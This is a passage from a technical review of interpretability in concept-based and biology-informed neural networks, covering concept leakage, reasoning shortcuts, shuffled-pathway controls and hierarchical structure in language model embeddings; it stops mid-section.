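Suppose a model receives only the true values of its concepts, each either 0 or 1, and has to name the class. It can't tell apart two pictures with the same combination of values c, so it must give both the same answer. The best answer is the most common class among the pictures with that combination, which limits accuracy to

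$$A_{\max} = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\max_{y} P(y \mid c).$$

Here P(c) is the share of pictures with combination c, and P(y | c) is the share of those pictures that belong to class y.

Take four equally common birds (gull, robin, crow and raven) and two concepts, "black" and "red breast":

| Black | Red breast | Birds | Share of pictures | Share of the commonest bird | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
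| 0 | 0 | gull | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | robin | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | crow, raven | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The contributions add up to 0.75, so no model can exceed 75% accuracy with these concepts. A larger network or more training pictures won't help. The list needs another concept that separates crows from ravens, such as the shape of the tail.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, estimated such ceilings by training classifiers on the true values of the concepts. With all 18 concepts for a collection of skin lesions, a classifier told benign from malignant with 99.9% accuracy. When they removed a large share of the concepts, accuracy fell to 84.0%. On CUB, the standard collection of bird photographs, it fell from 100% to 83.6%.

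The perfect score on CUB depends on how people applied the labels. Koh and colleagues reduced the collection's attributes to 112 concepts and used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels, so the labels identify the species even when the photograph shows only the bird's head. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the original annotations for the same 112 concepts, which describe each photograph separately, and the best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy. Each photograph had only one annotator, an online worker, so errors account for some of the drop, and Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as a reference point rather than a strict limit.

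### Gaps in WordNet and the Gene Ontology

A taxonomy has a particularly low ceiling if its general categories are the only concepts. In WordNet, lion and tiger both fall under "big cat", so they share every ancestor, and a list of ancestors can't separate them. If N equally common classes fall under G parents, the formula gives a ceiling of G/N, or 20% for 100 classes under 20 parents. Stripes would separate a tiger from a lion, but WordNet's noun hierarchy doesn't record that tigers are striped. It also has no categories for contexts, as the naming of the bird–plane group showed. Wang and Paschke also note that categories close in meaning may not look alike.

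The Gene Ontology's gaps reflect what biologists have chosen to study. Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, counted the manual annotations of human protein-coding genes in 2015. 16% of the genes had 58% of the annotations, and a third had none, so a hard mask would exclude that third. Genes in these gaps can be medically useful. Tomczak and colleagues cite a set of 11 genes that can reveal sepsis two to five days before doctors diagnose it. Seven had fewer than ten publications each, compared with more than 7,700 for TP53.

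Revisions fill some of these gaps, but they also change what earlier data appear to show. Tomczak and colleagues searched gene lists from 104 disease analyses for Gene Ontology terms that were more common on each list than expected by chance. They repeated this enrichment analysis with versions of the ontology and its annotations from 2004 to 2015. To compare two results, they divided the number of terms found in both by the number found in either, which gives 1 for identical results and 0 for results with no terms in common.

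The 2004 ontology combined with 2015 annotations had a median score of 0.27 against a 2015 reference. Using old annotations affected the score more than using an old ontology. The median never exceeded 0.10 when the 2015 ontology was combined with annotations from the years up to 2010.

Biologists have known since 1981 that the body produces interferon-gamma in response to influenza, but the term "response to interferon-gamma" entered the ontology only in 2008. Until 2011, the term covered only 15 genes. Two of those were among the 967 genes on the influenza list, too few for the analysis to detect the response. By 2012 the term covered 87 genes, and the analysis detected the response. A visible neural network built in 2010 would have had only 15 genes feeding its unit for this response, so its explanations of influenza data could easily have missed it too.

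Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018), in *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology*, found more stability in a larger sample. They analysed 2,573 published gene lists twice, once with the ontology from around the time of publication and once with the 2018 version. They called a list stable if its two results were more alike than the results for 95% of pairs of unrelated lists. Overall, 53% of the lists were stable, with 71% stable among those up to ten years old and 38% among those older than twelve years. The test is lenient because unrelated lists have so few terms in common that a list can pass with very little overlap between its two results.

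Whether a result counts as stable also depends on how exact the match must be. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* describes work by Groß and colleagues, who found surprisingly stable results when they counted similar terms as matches. A general conclusion, such as "the immune system is involved", may therefore hold up better after the ontology is revised than a claim about one named term, which is the kind of claim that makes up a visible network's explanations.

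### How leakage gets around the ceiling

Most concept bottlenecks pass on probabilities instead of zeros and ones, and this lets them exceed the ceiling. Suppose the network in the bird example gives "black" a probability of 0.95 on ravens and 0.90 on crows, because it has detected the difference in their tails. The last layer can then calculate the raven's lead over the crow as

$$200\,(\hat{c}_{\text{black}} - 0.925),$$

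which is +5 for ravens and −5 for crows. A lead of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, so accuracy rises from 75% to nearly 100%. The concept predictions still look correct, since both birds are black and both values round to 1.

However, the explanation is now false, because the model's concepts attribute the answer "raven" to the bird's black color, and crows are equally black. Corrections also go wrong. If a birdwatcher confirms that a crow is black and sets the value to 1, the lead becomes +15 and the model answers "raven" with near certainty.

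*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of leakage in which a model encodes a basketball team's name in the value for "young" and uses it to help classify a person as male.

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does. For concept i, their concepts-task leakage score is

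$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is the mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. With four equally likely birds, H(y) is 2 bits. The true value of "black" removes 1 bit, because it halves the possibilities. The leaky value removes 1.5 bits, because it also separates crow from raven, so the score is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25. A second score measures how much more information the predicted concepts contain about one another than the true ones do.

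Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, and both had concept and class accuracies that were perfect to three decimal places. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, one model's accuracy stayed the same and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The second model had learned to rely on details of the predicted values that the true values lacked.

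The same researchers compared complete and incomplete concept lists across 15 combinations of data set and training setting. Incomplete lists led to more leakage in 14 of them. Giving concept errors more weight in the loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

But a low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the class from the image, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information about the class.

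Saralajew and colleagues tested for such bypasses on CUB. They trained a simple classifier on each model's concept scores alone, then on the scores rounded to 0 or 1, and compared the results with the model's own accuracy:

| Training labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | From concept scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set per photograph | Concept bottleneck | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
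| One set per photograph | Concept embedding model | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| One set per species | Concept bottleneck | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| One set per species | Concept embedding model | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

When each photograph has its own labels, the concept embedding model's scores account for all but 15 points of its accuracy. The remaining information is in its concept vectors, which Hill and colleagues' Concept Splitting searches for sub-concepts. The method therefore learns the lower levels of a hierarchy from information that an audit would count as leakage.

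Rounding is the obvious defence, since it removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.90. It brings the concept embedding model close to the 37.5% that the true annotations support, but only with separate labels for each photograph. With one set of labels per species, rounding removes almost nothing, because a network can recognise the species from any part of the picture and then output that species' standard list of concepts, including those the photograph doesn't show. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two kinds of labels agree on only about 82% of photograph–concept pairs. A network that reported only what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% on the species labels, yet both models scored about 95%. The extra accuracy must come from cues to the species, so it is evidence against the explanation.

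To find those cues, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture could influence each concept score. Using the species labels, they trained networks on the concepts alone and measured how well the resulting scores identified the species. A standard network, which can combine evidence from across the picture, reached 72% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and to 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Some of that loss is expected, because a tiny patch can't show the shape of a wing. The networks also differed in more than patch size.

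Even the network with 33-pixel patches often relied on the wrong part of the image. Its strongest evidence fell close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, and it often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. Training on separate labels for each photograph narrowed the gap, with 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

In another test, the researchers blurred the body part that a concept describes. The concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's species prediction changed in 19% of cases, so a user could see a different prediction with almost the same explanation.

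### Reasoning shortcuts

A leaky unit still predicts the concept it is named after, but a unit can also represent something else entirely while the model satisfies every rule its designers wrote. This can happen in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network that detects concepts with logical rules that derive an answer from them. The training data often label only the answer, so the network has to learn what each concept means from the rules.

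*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of concept predictions that fits the training data as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the "red light" unit learns to fire for both, and the "pedestrian" unit never fires. The car still makes the right decision in every training scene, so training doesn't correct either unit.

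The mistake matters when someone adds a second rule that uses the same concepts. In an emergency, the car may proceed as long as there are no pedestrians:

| Scene | "Pedestrian" unit | "Red light" unit | Normal decision | Emergency decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, green light | off | off | go (correct) | go (correct) |
| Clear road, red light | off | on | stop (correct) | go (correct) |
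| Pedestrian, green light | off | on | stop (correct) | go (wrong) |

In the last scene the car drives towards the pedestrian because it applies the emergency rule correctly to a false description of the road. Its explanation was already wrong under the normal rule, when it stopped for a pedestrian but reported a red light. Someone who checked only its decisions would not have noticed the error.

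*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The rule "pedestrian or red light" means the same with the two concepts swapped, so it can't determine which unit should stand for which concept. The paper proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no fast method works for every set of rules unless P equals NP.

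An is-a taxonomy has many symmetries. If "cat" and "dog" both fall under "mammal" and have nothing below them, a network can swap their units without violating any link. Checking that "mammal" is active whenever "cat" is active therefore does not show that the "cat" unit detects cats.

Labels for the concepts remove this freedom, so the bottleneck of Koh and colleagues is less affected. Visible neural networks usually lack such labels. If two terms have the same genes and the same parents, nothing in training determines which unit represents which term.

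Another remedy is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. Emergency scenes with pedestrians would have exposed the car's mistake, because the shortcut gives the wrong decision there. This works only if the designers can find tasks on which the shortcut fails.

### Measuring completeness

Defenders of fixed ontologies can reply that these failures call for better checks, and that designers should test a list of concepts before they build on it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes a list as complete when

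$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0,$$

meaning that someone who knows the true concepts C learns almost nothing more about the class Y by seeing the picture X. In the bird example, the picture still settles one bit of uncertainty for crows and ravens and none for the other half of the birds, so the list falls short by an average of 0.5 bits.

Parisini and colleagues recommend a practical version of the test, in which designers train a series of classifiers on the true concept values, starting with a linear one. If even the most flexible classifier does badly, the concept list is probably incomplete.

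A linear classifier alone isn't enough to test whether a list of concepts is missing information. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives an example in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the answer, but no linear classifier can compute it from them. A designer who tried only a linear classifier would add concepts the list didn't need.

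The test doesn't make the model harder to audit, but it requires true concept labels, and the result depends on whether those labels describe each picture or only its class. It also can't repair a list that fails. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if no further concept labels are available, the task doesn't suit a concept-based model.

### Adding a residual channel

Espinosa Zarlenga considers that conclusion impractical because most real concept lists are incomplete. He proposes "benign leakage", which lets the missing information through but keeps it separate from the named concepts. One way to do this is to give the last layer extra unnamed activations, called a residual or side channel. The third part of Steerling-8B's internal vectors is such a channel.

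A model with a residual channel could ignore its concepts. To discourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the model's error when every concept is set to its true value. To keep that error low, the last layer must use the concepts, and the residual channel must supply the information they lack.

He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts and a residual channel of 500 activations. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck designed to prevent leakage, and the two predicted the concepts almost equally well. He also compared the five largest weights in each model's last layer for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as in two leak-free bottlenecks trained from different random starting points.

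These results show that a residual channel need not make the named concepts useless, but not that the concepts explain the predictions. Five large weights can match while hundreds of smaller ones together determine the prediction, and the 26-point gain suggests that the unnamed activations often determine it.

Corrections are also less safe than the test suggests, because the extra loss term covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, examines what happens when someone corrects only a few. If a network often misses hooked beaks and its residual channel has learned to compensate, correcting "hooked beak" counts the same evidence twice, which can push the answer towards the wrong species.

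Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, the average error rose above its starting level at some point in 91.2% of the orders. Adding a penalty for each single correction that increased the error reduced this figure to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The increases in error were small on average but may have been larger for individual pictures. Corrections were more often harmful when the list left out more of what the task required.

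Debot and Marra offer a way to measure how much a model depends on its residual channel. They replace the channel's content with something unrelated to the picture and count how often the answer stays the same:

$$\mathrm{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}[y_x = \bar{y}_x]\big].$$

Here y_x is the model's usual answer for picture x, and ȳ_x is its answer without the channel's information. If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the Sidechannel Independence Score is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 63%. Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy scored low, and that penalizing changed answers made them rely more on their concepts.

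An auditor can use this score to find the predictions that depend on the channel, but can't tell what the model relied on for them, because nothing in the channel has a name. The model could be using a legitimate feature that the list omits, or a spurious one such as the sky behind the bird.

### Extending the list

Adding concepts seems better for auditors because it names the missing information, but each new concept needs a definition, labels and a check that its unit detects the right thing. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, describes how hard it is to find a list of concepts that is sufficient for the task but short enough for people to inspect.

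A long list of concepts can also restore accuracy without describing what the model uses. Many recent systems, including Concept Flow Models, score concepts with CLIP's vectors. Wang and Paschke cite earlier findings that accuracy stays high even with random concepts, once there are nearly as many concepts as dimensions in the vectors.

Linear algebra explains why. Let z be a picture's vector with d dimensions, and let the rows of a matrix C be the vectors of d concepts. The concept scores are s = Cz. If the concept vectors are linearly independent, C has an inverse, and any linear classifier with weights w can be rewritten as

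$$w \cdot z = \big((C^{-1})^{\top} w\big) \cdot s.$$

The scores therefore contain everything that was in the original vector, whatever the concepts are called. With 512 dimensions, 512 unrelated words could support a bird classifier as accurate as one that uses the vectors directly, and its explanations would be given in those words. High accuracy after extending a list is weak evidence that the new concepts are the right ones, which is one reason Wang and Paschke limit each branching point of their tree to a small set of concepts.

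Extending a published ontology also raises a problem of authority. If a hospital adds its own term for an unstudied group of genes, that term has no public definition. If it instead waits for the curators to add the term, it has to rebuild and retrain the network on the new release, and explanations from the two versions may differ even for the same patient.

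## Whether a true hierarchy works better than a random one

Rebuilding a network for every release of an ontology is worthwhile only if the ontology's links help the network. Good accuracy doesn't show that they do, because P-NET's advantage over a dense network, for example, could come from its sparse wiring alone. To test this, researchers shuffle which genes belong to which pathway, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and retrain it on the same data. If the shuffled network predicts just as well, the published pathway memberships did not improve the predictions.

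### What a shuffle keeps

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, write the links as a table in which a_ij is 1 if gene i belongs to pathway j and 0 otherwise. Their shuffle draws a new table a′ at random, on the condition that

$$\sum_i a'_{ij} = \sum_i a_{ij} \quad \text{for every pathway } j.$$

Each pathway keeps its number of genes, so the total number of links also stays the same. Nothing fixes the number of pathways per gene. A small example with four genes and two pathways shows why that matters:

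| | Pathway P | Pathway Q | Pathways that contain gene A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published links | A, B, C | A, D | 2 |
| Shuffle that keeps pathway sizes | B, C, D | C, D | 0 |
| Shuffle that also keeps pathways per gene | A, C, D | A, B | 2 |

Published links record which genes work together. They also give some genes, often the well-studied ones, many more routes to the output than others. A shuffle that keeps only the pathway sizes destroys both properties, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing either one, though if accuracy holds up, neither was helping much.

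### Fifteen networks against their shuffled versions

Caranzano and colleagues found 20 published networks built on pathway databases and could obtain working code and data for 15. They ran each network 20 times with its published links and 20 times with shuffled ones, each time on a new random 80/20 split of the data into training and test sets. The shuffled networks used settings tuned for the published links, which if anything favoured the published versions.

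No network did significantly better with its published links than with random ones, and PathDNN, DeepKEGG and MPVNN did significantly worse. The table gives average scores for these three networks and three others. R² is the share of variance that the predictions explain, and the concordance index is the share of patient pairs that the network ranks correctly by risk.

| Network | Task | Measure | Published links | Shuffled links |
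|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | State of prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.892 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | Concordance index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

For P-NET, the shuffled figure comes from a version that randomises both the links from genes to pathways and the links between pathways. The biological information in P-NET's links therefore explains little, if any, of its advantage over a dense network.

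The three losses are small, and with 15 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone should produce about one significant difference. MPVNN's results also varied widely between cancers, which its average doesn't show. The shuffled version scored 0.746 against 0.651 on colorectal cancer, while the version with published links scored 0.710 against 0.598 on liver cancer. "No significant difference" also doesn't mean that the two versions are equal. PASNet's score varied by about 0.067 from run to run, so 20 runs could easily miss a gain of one point. But if pathway knowledge gave a large and general advantage, it should have appeared in at least one of the 15 comparisons.

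For five of the networks, Caranzano and colleagues drew 30 shuffles and ran each 20 times. The original shuffle's average fell within the normal spread, so a lucky shuffle doesn't explain the result. They also removed the most predictive genes step by step, in case a few strong genes were hiding a benefit from the pathways. The networks with real pathways and those with shuffled ones performed about equally well at every step.

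The researchers also tested whether pathway databases supply the right amount of sparseness. In the same five networks, they drew random links at several densities, removing between 60% and 99% of all possible connections. Pathway databases typically remove 97% to 99%. The databases' density did about as well as the best one in three networks and significantly worse in the other two, BINN and DeepKEGG. This test somewhat favors the random links, because the researchers compared the densities on the test data, and the best of several will look good partly by luck. They recommend choosing the density on separate validation data, like any other setting.

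Caranzano and colleagues then asked whether shuffling damages the explanations. Of the 100 features that mattered most to DeepKEGG, 21 were already known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 of the top 100 for the shuffled version. Both versions of PINNet gave known Alzheimer's genes significantly more importance than other genes. The two versions' full feature rankings had a correlation of 0.56 for BINN and 0.4 for PASNet.

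These comparisons concern the inputs, and shuffling doesn't change what an input stands for. The TP53 input still holds TP53's measurements, whichever units it connects to, so a network can find the right genes without information from the pathways. This method can't show whether the pathway units mean anything. The researchers had to leave PathCNN out of the comparison because its explanations are given in terms of whole pathways, and after a shuffle its inputs no longer correspond to any real pathway.

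### Wiring learned from the data

Links learned from the data might do better than random ones, even if published links do not. In *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023) compared published, random and learned links using the protein-coding DNA of 3,318 patients with inflammatory bowel disease and 480 healthy people. The network first reduces the variants in each of 23,177 genes to a single number. It then connects each gene to one hidden unit, and the units to the prediction.

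They filled in the connections between genes and units in four ways, always with the same number of units and links:

- **Published:** each gene goes to one of its pathways in KEGG, a widely used pathway database.
- **Random:** each gene goes to a unit chosen by chance.
- **Learned by rewiring:** a method called RigL changes the links during training.
- **Learned by penalty:** a heavy penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero.

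The random links did about as well as KEGG's, and both kinds of learned links did worse than the random ones. Verplaetse and colleagues suspect that choosing links during training gives the network another way to fit noise.

| Connections between genes and prediction | AUC | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden units: each gene feeds the prediction directly | 0.753 | 24,379 |
| One KEGG pathway per gene | 0.758 | 25,503 |
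| One random unit per gene | 0.759 | 25,503 |
| Dense: every gene feeds every unit | 0.743 | 6,515,063 |

This was a weak test of KEGG, which covered only a third of the genes. The other 15,219 went to a single "dummy" unit, so for most genes the network contained no pathway knowledge to shuffle. The pathway layer also made little difference, since a network without one scored within 0.005 of the network with KEGG's. Still, adding more biological knowledge didn't help. When Verplaetse and colleagues gave each gene all of its KEGG pathways, the AUC was 0.756, and when they added a layer of known gene–gene interactions, it fell to 0.729.

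Their best model averages the predictions of 100 networks, each with different random links. It reached 0.776 when every network connected only three quarters of the genes. They compared it with a single KEGG network, so much of the gain may come from averaging. The model's units are also hard to interpret, because a gene shares a unit with different genes in each network.

Researchers can also derive the links from data before they train the network. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* to predict when maize plants flower. They selected about 1,000 genes whose activity predicted flowering time, found the DNA variants associated with each gene's activity, and connected each variant only to the genes it was associated with. When trained on a fifth of the plant lines, the network outperformed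 a standard linear model in most comparisons. This doesn't show that the links helped, because the improvement could have come from the network's nonlinear units or the choice of genes. The links also depended on the sample, with the number of selected genes ranging from 848 to 1,271 across splits of the data.

### Where real links did better

*DeepGAMI* (Chandrashekar, Alatkar and colleagues, 2023) presents a network that predicts brain disorders from DNA variants and gene activity. Its first layer links variants to genes whose activity they are associated with in brain tissue, and regulatory genes to the genes they control. On two schizophrenia tasks and one Alzheimer's task, these real links worked better than random ones, and a mix of real and random links performed in between.

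One would expect that ordering if the biology helps, but the control is looser than Caranzano and colleagues'. Chandrashekar and colleagues don't say whether the random networks had as many links as the real ones. In the mixed version, each real link had an 80% chance of inclusion and every other possible link a 20% chance. If 100 of 10,000 possible links were real, this rule would keep about 80 of them and add about 1,980 false ones, making the network about 20 times as dense as the original. If the random networks were also denser, the real networks may have performed better because they had fewer links. DeepGAMI also did worse on schizophrenia without any biological links. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients and on healthy people, was 0.835, against 0.867 with the links, but this comparison can't separate the effect of biology from that of sparseness either.

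*Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* (Evans, Mills and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest result in favour of real links. Its network predicts how a drug changes the activity of many genes in a cell. The units stand for drugs, proteins and RNA molecules, and the links stand for known interactions between them. With the real links, the network performed 24% better on average than with random ones (95% confidence interval 11% to 40%), and it did better in all three experiments, each of which used a different set of pathways. The random version still outperformed three standard kinds of graph neural network, so part of the design's success doesn't depend on true links. Kontolati and colleagues cite a study by Pedersen and colleagues in which randomising the links clearly lowered performance.

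| Study | Source of the real links | What the random links keep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caranzano and colleagues | Mostly general pathway databases | Number of genes in each pathway | Real links never significantly better, and worse in 3 of 15 networks |
| Verplaetse and colleagues | KEGG, for a third of the genes | Number of links and units | No difference |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | Associations and gene regulation, largely from brain tissue | Not stated | Real links better on all three tasks |
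| Evans and colleagues | Known interactions of drugs, proteins and RNA | Number of links of each type | Real links 24% better |

The number of outputs probably explains some of the disagreement. Most of the pathway networks have one output per patient, and every pathway leads to it. If a shuffle puts a gene in the wrong pathway, the gene's measurement still reaches the output, and training can adjust the weights on the new route. Evans and colleagues' network instead has a separate output for each gene it predicts. Information moves one link per layer, so a drug can influence only the outputs within a limited number of steps. Random links may cut the drug off from the genes it really affects, and training can't restore the connection.

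DeepGAMI doesn't fit this explanation, because it also has a single output, which every unit in its first layer reaches. If its advantage is real, it may come from the content of the links. These links come largely from the tissue where the disease occurs, whereas a general database describes what a pathway does without regard to tissue or disease. Caranzano and colleagues likewise suggest that pathway databases are too static and incomplete to help.

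Evans and colleagues' random networks keep the total number of links but not the number per protein, so a protein with hundreds of known partners ends up with about as many as any other. Some of the 24% could therefore come from knowing which proteins have many partners rather than which proteins interact. Shuffling the partners while keeping each protein's number of links the same would separate these two effects.

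Published wiring can contain errors without doing harm, partly because training can suppress false links. According to Kontolati and colleagues, Nordenstorm and colleagues deliberately added false links to a biological network, and training reduced the weights on those links to almost nothing, provided that the loss penalized large weights strongly enough. A false link is thus fairly harmless, unlike a missing one.

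### Retraining P-NET

Even if the pathways don't improve accuracy, they might still give a sound explanation of the prediction. For that, a pathway's importance must at least not depend on chance or on the shape of the ontology. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) tested P-NET for both kinds of dependence in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*.

They first retrained P-NET 50 times on the same patients, changing only the random starting weights. The new networks predicted about as well as the original. Many units kept similar importance scores, but a considerable number didn't. In the fifth and sixth layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. The results for DTox, a similar network, were much less stable. Its importance scores had a correlation of 0.98 between some pairs of runs and −0.98 between others, so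 the units ranked highest in one run could be ranked lowest in another. These figures also make Caranzano and colleagues' correlations of 0.56 and 0.4 harder to interpret, because scores from two runs of the same network may agree no better than scores from a real and a shuffled one.

To test whether the wiring itself affected the importance scores, Esser-Skala and Fortelny then replaced the patients' data with artificial inputs that each predicted the answer perfectly. Every gene was now equally informative, so any difference in importance between units had to come from the wiring. Clear differences appeared, and the same ones recurred in every retraining. The top units had far higher importance scores with the real data than with the artificial inputs, but many others had scores that were no higher, or even lower.

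A second control kept the real data but shuffled the patients' labels, so there was nothing true to learn. The AUC fell to about 0.5, as expected, but the importance scores stayed on a similar scale and had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the true labels. A reader would have had trouble telling from the importance scores alone that the network had learned nothing.

Even after P-NET's correction for the number of direct links each unit has, importance scores correlated strongly with reachability, the number of units from which some path leads to a given unit. They correlated more weakly with the number of direct links. Suppose one pathway has two sub-pathways with 50 different genes each, and another has five genes and no sub-pathways. The first has fewer direct links (two rather than five), but 102 units can reach it, compared with five for the second. Correcting for direct links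 doesn't remove this advantage, which broad terms have by construction in a general-to-specific hierarchy.

To correct for this, Esser-Skala and Fortelny compare each unit's importance under the true labels with its importance under shuffled ones. The gene MDM4, which Elmarakeby and colleagues later tested in the laboratory, still stood out after this correction. So did AR, the androgen receptor gene, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer. TP53 scored lower with the true labels than with the shuffled ones, so its high rank before the correction came from its position in the network.

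The correction also made the explanations more specific to each cancer. The researchers trained P-NET on four kinds of cancer and compared the importance scores for every pair. Before correction, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, so the explanations were much the same whichever cancer the model was trained on. After correction, they ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. Some similarity is expected because cancers share biology, but a correction based on meaningless labels shouldn't remove that similarity.

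*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) had already described both the poor reproducibility and the effect of uneven connections. Yet Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biology-inspired models and found only one whose builders had trained it repeatedly and only one whose builders had compared its explanations with those from shuffled labels.

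### Accuracy as evidence for a name

In a shuffled network, the unit called "DNA repair" receives a random set of genes, so its name is wrong by construction. If that network predicts as well as the real one, good predictions can't show that the real one's names are right. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{accurate})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accurate})} = \frac{P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}.$$

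Here "right" means that the units compute what their names describe. When the true and random hierarchies give equal accuracy, the middle fraction is about 1, so the result doesn't change the odds that the names are right. The "DNA repair" unit in the true hierarchy may well track DNA repair, even though the network could have been as accurate without it.

There are separate reasons for doubt. *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*, a 2026 preprint by Caranzano and colleagues, argues that neither the learned weights nor the activations of pathway units need reflect biological mechanisms. As Kontolati and colleagues explain the problem, many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same predictions. The simplest case involves a unit that applies the function tanh to its input x, with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v:

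$$v \tanh(wx) = (-v)\tanh(-wx).$$

Reversing both signs doesn't change the output, but it changes whether a high activation means more DNA repair or less. As with reasoning shortcuts, training on the answer alone doesn't favor either set of signs.

Testing a name therefore means comparing the unit with the thing it is named after. Kontolati and colleagues did this in a simulation of how plants branch, where they knew all the true values. Their network had one unit for each of four substances. They gave it the correct links from genes to substances but trained it only on the time a bud takes to grow out. The activations of three units nonetheless tracked the true amounts of their substances, with absolute correlations of 0.93 for sucrose, 0.88 for auxin and 0.87 for cytokinins. The sign of the correlation varied randomly between training runs, as the equation allows. The fourth unit, for strigolactones,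 reached only 0.15. Changes in strigolactones had little effect on the bud in the simulation, so representing them would have done little to improve the network's predictions.

These correlations are better evidence for a unit's name than any accuracy figure, though they come from a case with four units and perfectly correct wiring. A stricter test would shuffle the links in the same simulation. If the "auxin" unit then no longer correlated with auxin but the predictions stayed as good, the published links would be justified as an explanation even though they didn't improve accuracy.

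## How closely learned hierarchies match human ones, and what agreement costs

A published hierarchy may add little to a network's accuracy because the network has already learned a similar one from its data. This seems likely for language models, which learn from text written by people who know that a dog is a mammal. It seems less likely for image models, since a bird in flight can look more like a plane than like a cat. Where the two hierarchies differ, designers also need to know whether moving the learned one closer to the human one makes the model less accurate.

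### Right angles in language models

A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector l(x). It also stores a vector g(y), called an unembedding, for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next depends on the inner product of the two:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(l(x) \cdot g(y)\big).$$

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for WordNet's hierarchy among the unembeddings of Google's model Gemma. They estimated a vector ℓ for each of 957 WordNet concepts from the unembeddings of the words that fall under it. Slides for the same paper by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) give the central prediction for a parent and child:

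$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \big(\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}\big).$$

The prediction follows from the requirement that moving along a concept's direction change that concept and nothing else. Pushing the model from "bird" towards "mammal" should change which animal it names, but not how likely it is to name an animal. Suppose the vector for "animal" is (2, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1) and "bird" is (2, −1). The "animal" vector has an inner product of 4 with both others, so replacing "bird" with "mammal" leaves the "animal" score unchanged. The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is (0, 1), which is at right angles to the "animal" vector.

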